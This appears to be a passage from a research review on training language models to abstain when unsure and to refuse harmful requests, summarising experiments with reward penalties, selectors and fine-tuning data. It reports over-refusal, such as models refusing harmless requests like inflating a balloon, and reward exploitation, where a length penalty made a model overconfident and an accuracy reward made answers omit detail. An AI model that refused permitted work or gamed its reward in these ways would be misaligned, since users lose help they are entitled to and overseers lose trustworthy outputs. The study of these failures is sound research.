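| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
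|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but this follows from their measure, which subtracts 1 point per error. If it subtracted 3 points, only the model trained with a positive reward for abstaining would score higher than one that always abstains.

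### Choosing the penalty

The second half of *Honesty over Accuracy* describes Reinforced Hesitation, which uses the same rewards as *TruthRL* except that the reward for an error is −λ. The researchers trained a separate model for each value of λ. In the experiment closest to regulated content, they trained Qwen3 1.7B on 25,600 short medical exam questions, then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on longer patient descriptions from another exam.

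| λ | Answering pays above | Short questions answered | Right, of those answered | Patient cases answered | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any confidence | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |

Raising the penalty λ for wrong answers made the model abstain more often, and this effect carried over to the longer questions. But at λ = 5 the model answered only 7 of every 100 short questions. With each error losing 5 points, it would earn about 1.6 points per 100 questions, barely more than a model that never answers. At λ = 10 it abstained more than 99 per cent of the time. This small model knew about half the answers and was rarely sure of any, so no penalty could make it both safe and useful.

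The model trained with λ = 0 answers almost everything, so it can be used to check whether the others abstained on the right questions. On hard competition mathematics, the λ = 0 version of a 4-billion-parameter model solved 88.5 per cent of all problems but only 33.6 per cent of those on which the λ = 1 version abstained. On the short medical questions the figures were 50.1 and 37.6 per cent, so the medical model was much worse at picking out the questions it would get wrong. This may be because a faulty calculation often leads to a visible contradiction, whereas a wrongly remembered drug name looks like a correct one.

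A company would prefer one model that becomes more careful when the prompt states a higher penalty for errors. Training with varying penalties in the prompt only slightly produced this behavior. On mathematics, raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 increased abstention by 8 percentage points, compared with a 34-point difference between separately trained models.

An alternative is to ask the most cautious model first and, whenever it abstains, pass the question to a less cautious one. A chain of four models got 88.5 per cent of the mathematics problems right and 6.9 per cent wrong. The λ = 1 model alone got 87.6 per cent right and 6.3 per cent wrong, so the extra models added almost nothing.

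### Saying what is missing

"I don't know" gives a user little to work with. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) also rewarded the model for explaining why it could not answer. For example, when a problem asks for x² + y without defining y, the model earns the full reward only if it abstains and points out that y is undefined. A second model compares the explanation with a reference.

| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
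|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" without the right explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

Every correctly formatted response earns another point. The trained model, a version of Qwen2.5 3B, abstained on 68.1 per cent of the unanswerable test questions, up from 9.4, and correctly explained the problem in 55.1 per cent, up from 0.6. It also answered 57.2 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, up from 48.8, while needless abstentions rose only from 18.8 to 20.4 per cent.

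These tests came from the same sources as the examples used for SFT before reinforcement learning. On a set the model had not seen in training, abstention rose only from 30.0 to 40.1 per cent. The reward for explanations also contributed less than the headline result suggests. Without it, the model still explained 50.2 per cent of the unanswerable questions correctly, mostly because it had learned how from worked examples.

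The left-hand column of the reward table is a concern for regulated content. If a question has an answer and the model has a 5 per cent chance of guessing it, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns −1. The reward therefore teaches a model to notice defective questions but encourages it to guess when it lacks the knowledge. This would suit a dose-limit question that omits the patient's weight, but it would be harmful for a question about an obscure filing deadline, which has a definite answer that the model may not know.

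When Liang and colleagues removed the −1 penalty, abstention on unanswerable questions rose to 82.4 per cent, but needless abstentions also rose, to 36.2 per cent, which shows why they had included it. A reward that also penalised wrong answers might avoid both missed and needless abstentions, but they did not test one.

### Retraining the model or checking its answers

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared reinforcement learning with cheaper methods. They gave Qwen3 14B short factual questions, and tried:

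- a prompt that stated how confident the model had to be;
- reinforcement learning with an error penalty, in four variants;
- a filter like Moon's, which released an answer only if the original model rated it likely enough to be true;
- a selector, which worked like the filter but had first learned from 8,000 marked answers to tell right from wrong ones.

The table averages results for required confidence levels of 65 and 85 per cent. The score follows the rule from the theory but on a different scale, where a model that always abstains scores 0.

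| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong, of those answered | Score per 100 questions | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong, of those answered | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
| Reinforcement learning, best variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
| Filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |

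On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. A training run took about 40 minutes, compared with two hours for reinforcement learning.

This does not refute the success of *TruthRL*, because Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions and their results varied too much between runs to establish a gain from any of the changes they tested. In an earlier experiment with the same model, a reward that penalized errors did clearly better than a binary one. Still, their results suggest that a developer with a small budget should try a selector first.

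On NQ-Open, a second set of questions, no method scored better than always abstaining. The selector had learned its probabilities from TriviaQA and let through too many errors elsewhere, much as Moon's filter did. The poor score was partly due to the marking program, which accepted only exact matches. When the researchers reviewed 150 responses, they found that it had marked 40 correct ones wrong. After these corrections, the selector still scored slightly below zero.

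A separate selector also suits a firm that is satisfied with its chat model, because it leaves the model unchanged and so cannot alter its tone or policy refusals. But the selector can only release or withhold a whole answer. If a dosage answer omits the limit for patients under 50 kg, the selector can block the answer but cannot add the limit.

### Training only on claims the model can recall

SFT can also teach a model to abstain, if its examples stay within what the model knows. The most successful method that Becker and colleagues tested, Recall Rewrite, has four steps:

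1. A stronger model splits each example answer into separate claims.
2. It writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one.
4. The stronger model rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

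They then asked the trained models to describe 500 varied subjects and write 500 short biographies. The counts of unsupported claims were calculated from the reported totals and percentages.

| Training of Qwen3 4B and task | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Abstentions (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, varied subjects | 8,059 | about 2,460 | 2 |
| Recall Rewrite, varied subjects | 6,157 | about 1,160 | 55 |
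| Ordinary SFT, biographies | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 |
| Recall Rewrite, biographies | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 |

General ability fell slightly, with the average over tests of coding, mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions dropping from 69.8 to 68.9 per cent. The score for following instructions fell by 3.2 points because the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. Coverage fell more, with the model giving only half as many supported facts in its biographies.

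In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the examples but kept the number of refusals at 302. The model abstained on 214 biographies when the examples contained only known claims, on 13 when half the claims were known and on 4 when none were. The refusals therefore had little effect when the other examples taught the model to state facts it did not know. A developer who adds refusals to an existing dataset without checking the rest of it may see little benefit.

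### Accurate answers can become too short

A reward for accuracy can also change how much detail a model gives. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge model to split long answers into claims and check each one against a source. An answer received 1 point if the source supported every claim and 0 otherwise. To discourage thin answers, they subtracted 0.2 points from a bare answer and 0.1 from one with a little extra detail.

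Qwen3 4B's answers became much more accurate and shorter. When it answered from a supplied document, the share of fully supported answers rose from 47.1 to 79.4 per cent, and the average number of claims fell from 8.5 to 4.2. On a set of open factual questions without documents, the share rose from 38 to 73 per cent and the number of claims fell from 22.6 to 14.7.

The all-or-nothing reward helps explain this. Suppose each claim has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. A bare answer with four claims is fully right 81 per cent of the time and averages 0.81 − 0.2 = 0.61 points. A detailed answer with 12 claims is fully right only 54 per cent of the time and averages 0.54. If the chance for each claim were 99 per cent, the detailed answer would average 0.89 and the bare one 0.76. Under this reward, it is therefore sensible for an uncertain model to make fewer claims, but a summary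 of a regulation could then omit the exceptions.

They tried two other ways to encourage detail:

- **Comparison with the original model.** A judge model decided whether the new answer was more informative than the original model's. This did not noticeably increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge preferred the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many false statements.
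- **Counting claims.** The reward rose with the number of claims relative to the original answer. The model wrote more, but had the lowest accuracy of the three approaches on all three tests of long answers.

Answers became less accurate when training rewarded the amount of detail, and less detailed when it rewarded only accuracy. Neither the claim count nor the comparison distinguishes a necessary exception from padding. For regulated text, a grader could be given a list of required conditions and penalise only the omission of those.

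Wang and colleagues also found that trained abstention can depend on a single line in the prompt. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they tested it without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had apparently learned to abstain only when told it could. They advise putting the instruction in the system prompt. Firms that deploy such a model would also need to repeat the test whenever they edit that prompt.

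### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Developers often correct one feature of presentation at a time, for example by penalising length because reward models tend to favour long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment with such a length penalty on Llama 3.2 3B. Researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from a reward model's score and trained the chat model four times with each setting.

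| Measure after training | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Confidence as a guide to correctness (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Right answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage.

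This experiment comes close to the ideal of changing only the reward, and it gives mixed support to the view that preference training harms accuracy. Training on the ordinary reward model left trivia accuracy and stated confidence unchanged. Adding a rule about length then cut accuracy by 15 points. The paper's explanation is that training began to favor confidence instead of length, because hedges use tokens and reward models score them lower. Shorter answers may also have given the model less room to work out a fact before stating it.

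The paper also proves that testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot reveal this kind of failure. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and the same test scores, but different starting chat models. Training then has four different results:

- a clean improvement;
- an improvement that also shifts another bias;
- a shifted bias with no improvement;
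- an overcorrection that makes the answers worse.

To tell these apart, a developer has to train a chat model on the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to pick the best of several answers, and then examine the resulting answers. The paper recommends tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. It surveys 30 published corrections, none of which was reported fully enough to show that the bias had gone rather than moved.

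This is a good argument for tuning the aims together. When features of an answer are linked and a reward restrains only one of them, training can still exploit the others. But a combined reward won't necessarily satisfy every aim, as the attempts to encourage detail show.

### Policy refusal without the stock apology

The wording of refusals in the training data can affect which requests a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for refusing. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, keeping both parts of each refusal or only one.

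They tested each model on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" Each cell gives the share of requests the model answered in the two sets.

| Content of the safety examples | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless | Mistral 7B: harmful | Mistral 7B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% | 1%, 0% | 49%, 55% |
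| Stock phrase only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% | 5%, 1% | 56%, 53% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% | 4%, 6% | 75%, 77% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% | 6%, 8% | 83%, 85% |

With the stock phrase, the models often refused because of a single alarming word. One refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, saying this might cause harm. Moving the phrase to the end of the refusal helped, and removing it helped more. The best examples named the act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", so the model could learn what made the request harmful.

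Kim and Kim describe the reason-only models as comparable in safety to those trained on both parts. That is fair for prompts designed to get around safety training, which worked about as often on both. But on plain harmful requests, the share Mistral answered rose from 0 to 6 per cent in one of the sets. A developer might accept this for mild harms but not for requests about weapons. The experiment used few safety examples and models with no earlier chat training, so the effect could be smaller in a full post-training recipe.

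OpenAI's safe-completions, introduced in 2025, go further in the same direction. Earlier safety training mostly taught a model which requests to answer and which to refuse. Safe-completion training instead scores the answer for both safety and helpfulness, so the model can give general information on a sensitive subject while leaving out dangerous details. This suits medicine, where a question about the maximum dose of a drug may come from a nurse or from someone at risk of self-harm. It does not by itself make answers faithful to their sources, because an answer can be safe and helpful in tone while misstating the drug's leaflet.

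### Keeping truthfulness and policy refusal apart

Training a model to be more truthful may weaken its policy refusals. Research from 2025 found this effect and attributed it to internal features that truthfulness and refusal share. Keeping those features separate during training preserved the model's refusals. Son and colleagues found that abstention and policy refusal produce similar internal activity, which makes the result plausible.

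The experiments on rewards for abstention mainly tested factual, mathematical and medical questions, not harmful requests. A model that learns to abstain less often on questions it can answer might also become more willing to answer dangerous ones. A developer can easily check this by running the same safety tests before and after training.

Released models have to combine all these behaviours with many other skills. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, built mainly for coding, reasoning and agent tasks. The report treats agent training and alignment training as separate parts of post-training, and Reflection then merges expert models through on-policy distillation. This is one way to combine behaviours learned under different rewards, although the merged model may not fully keep each of them.

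Reflection's main safety result is that Beam refuses harmful requests or steers away from them 88.9 per cent of the time and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Reporting both figures is more informative than reporting a refusal rate alone. Beam did not comply with nearly one harmless request in five. If those requests resembled harmful ones, this rate of non-compliance would probably be lower in everyday use. Neither figure measures whether the answers were true, whether the model abstained when it lacked knowledge, or whether its summaries kept the conditions stated in a source.
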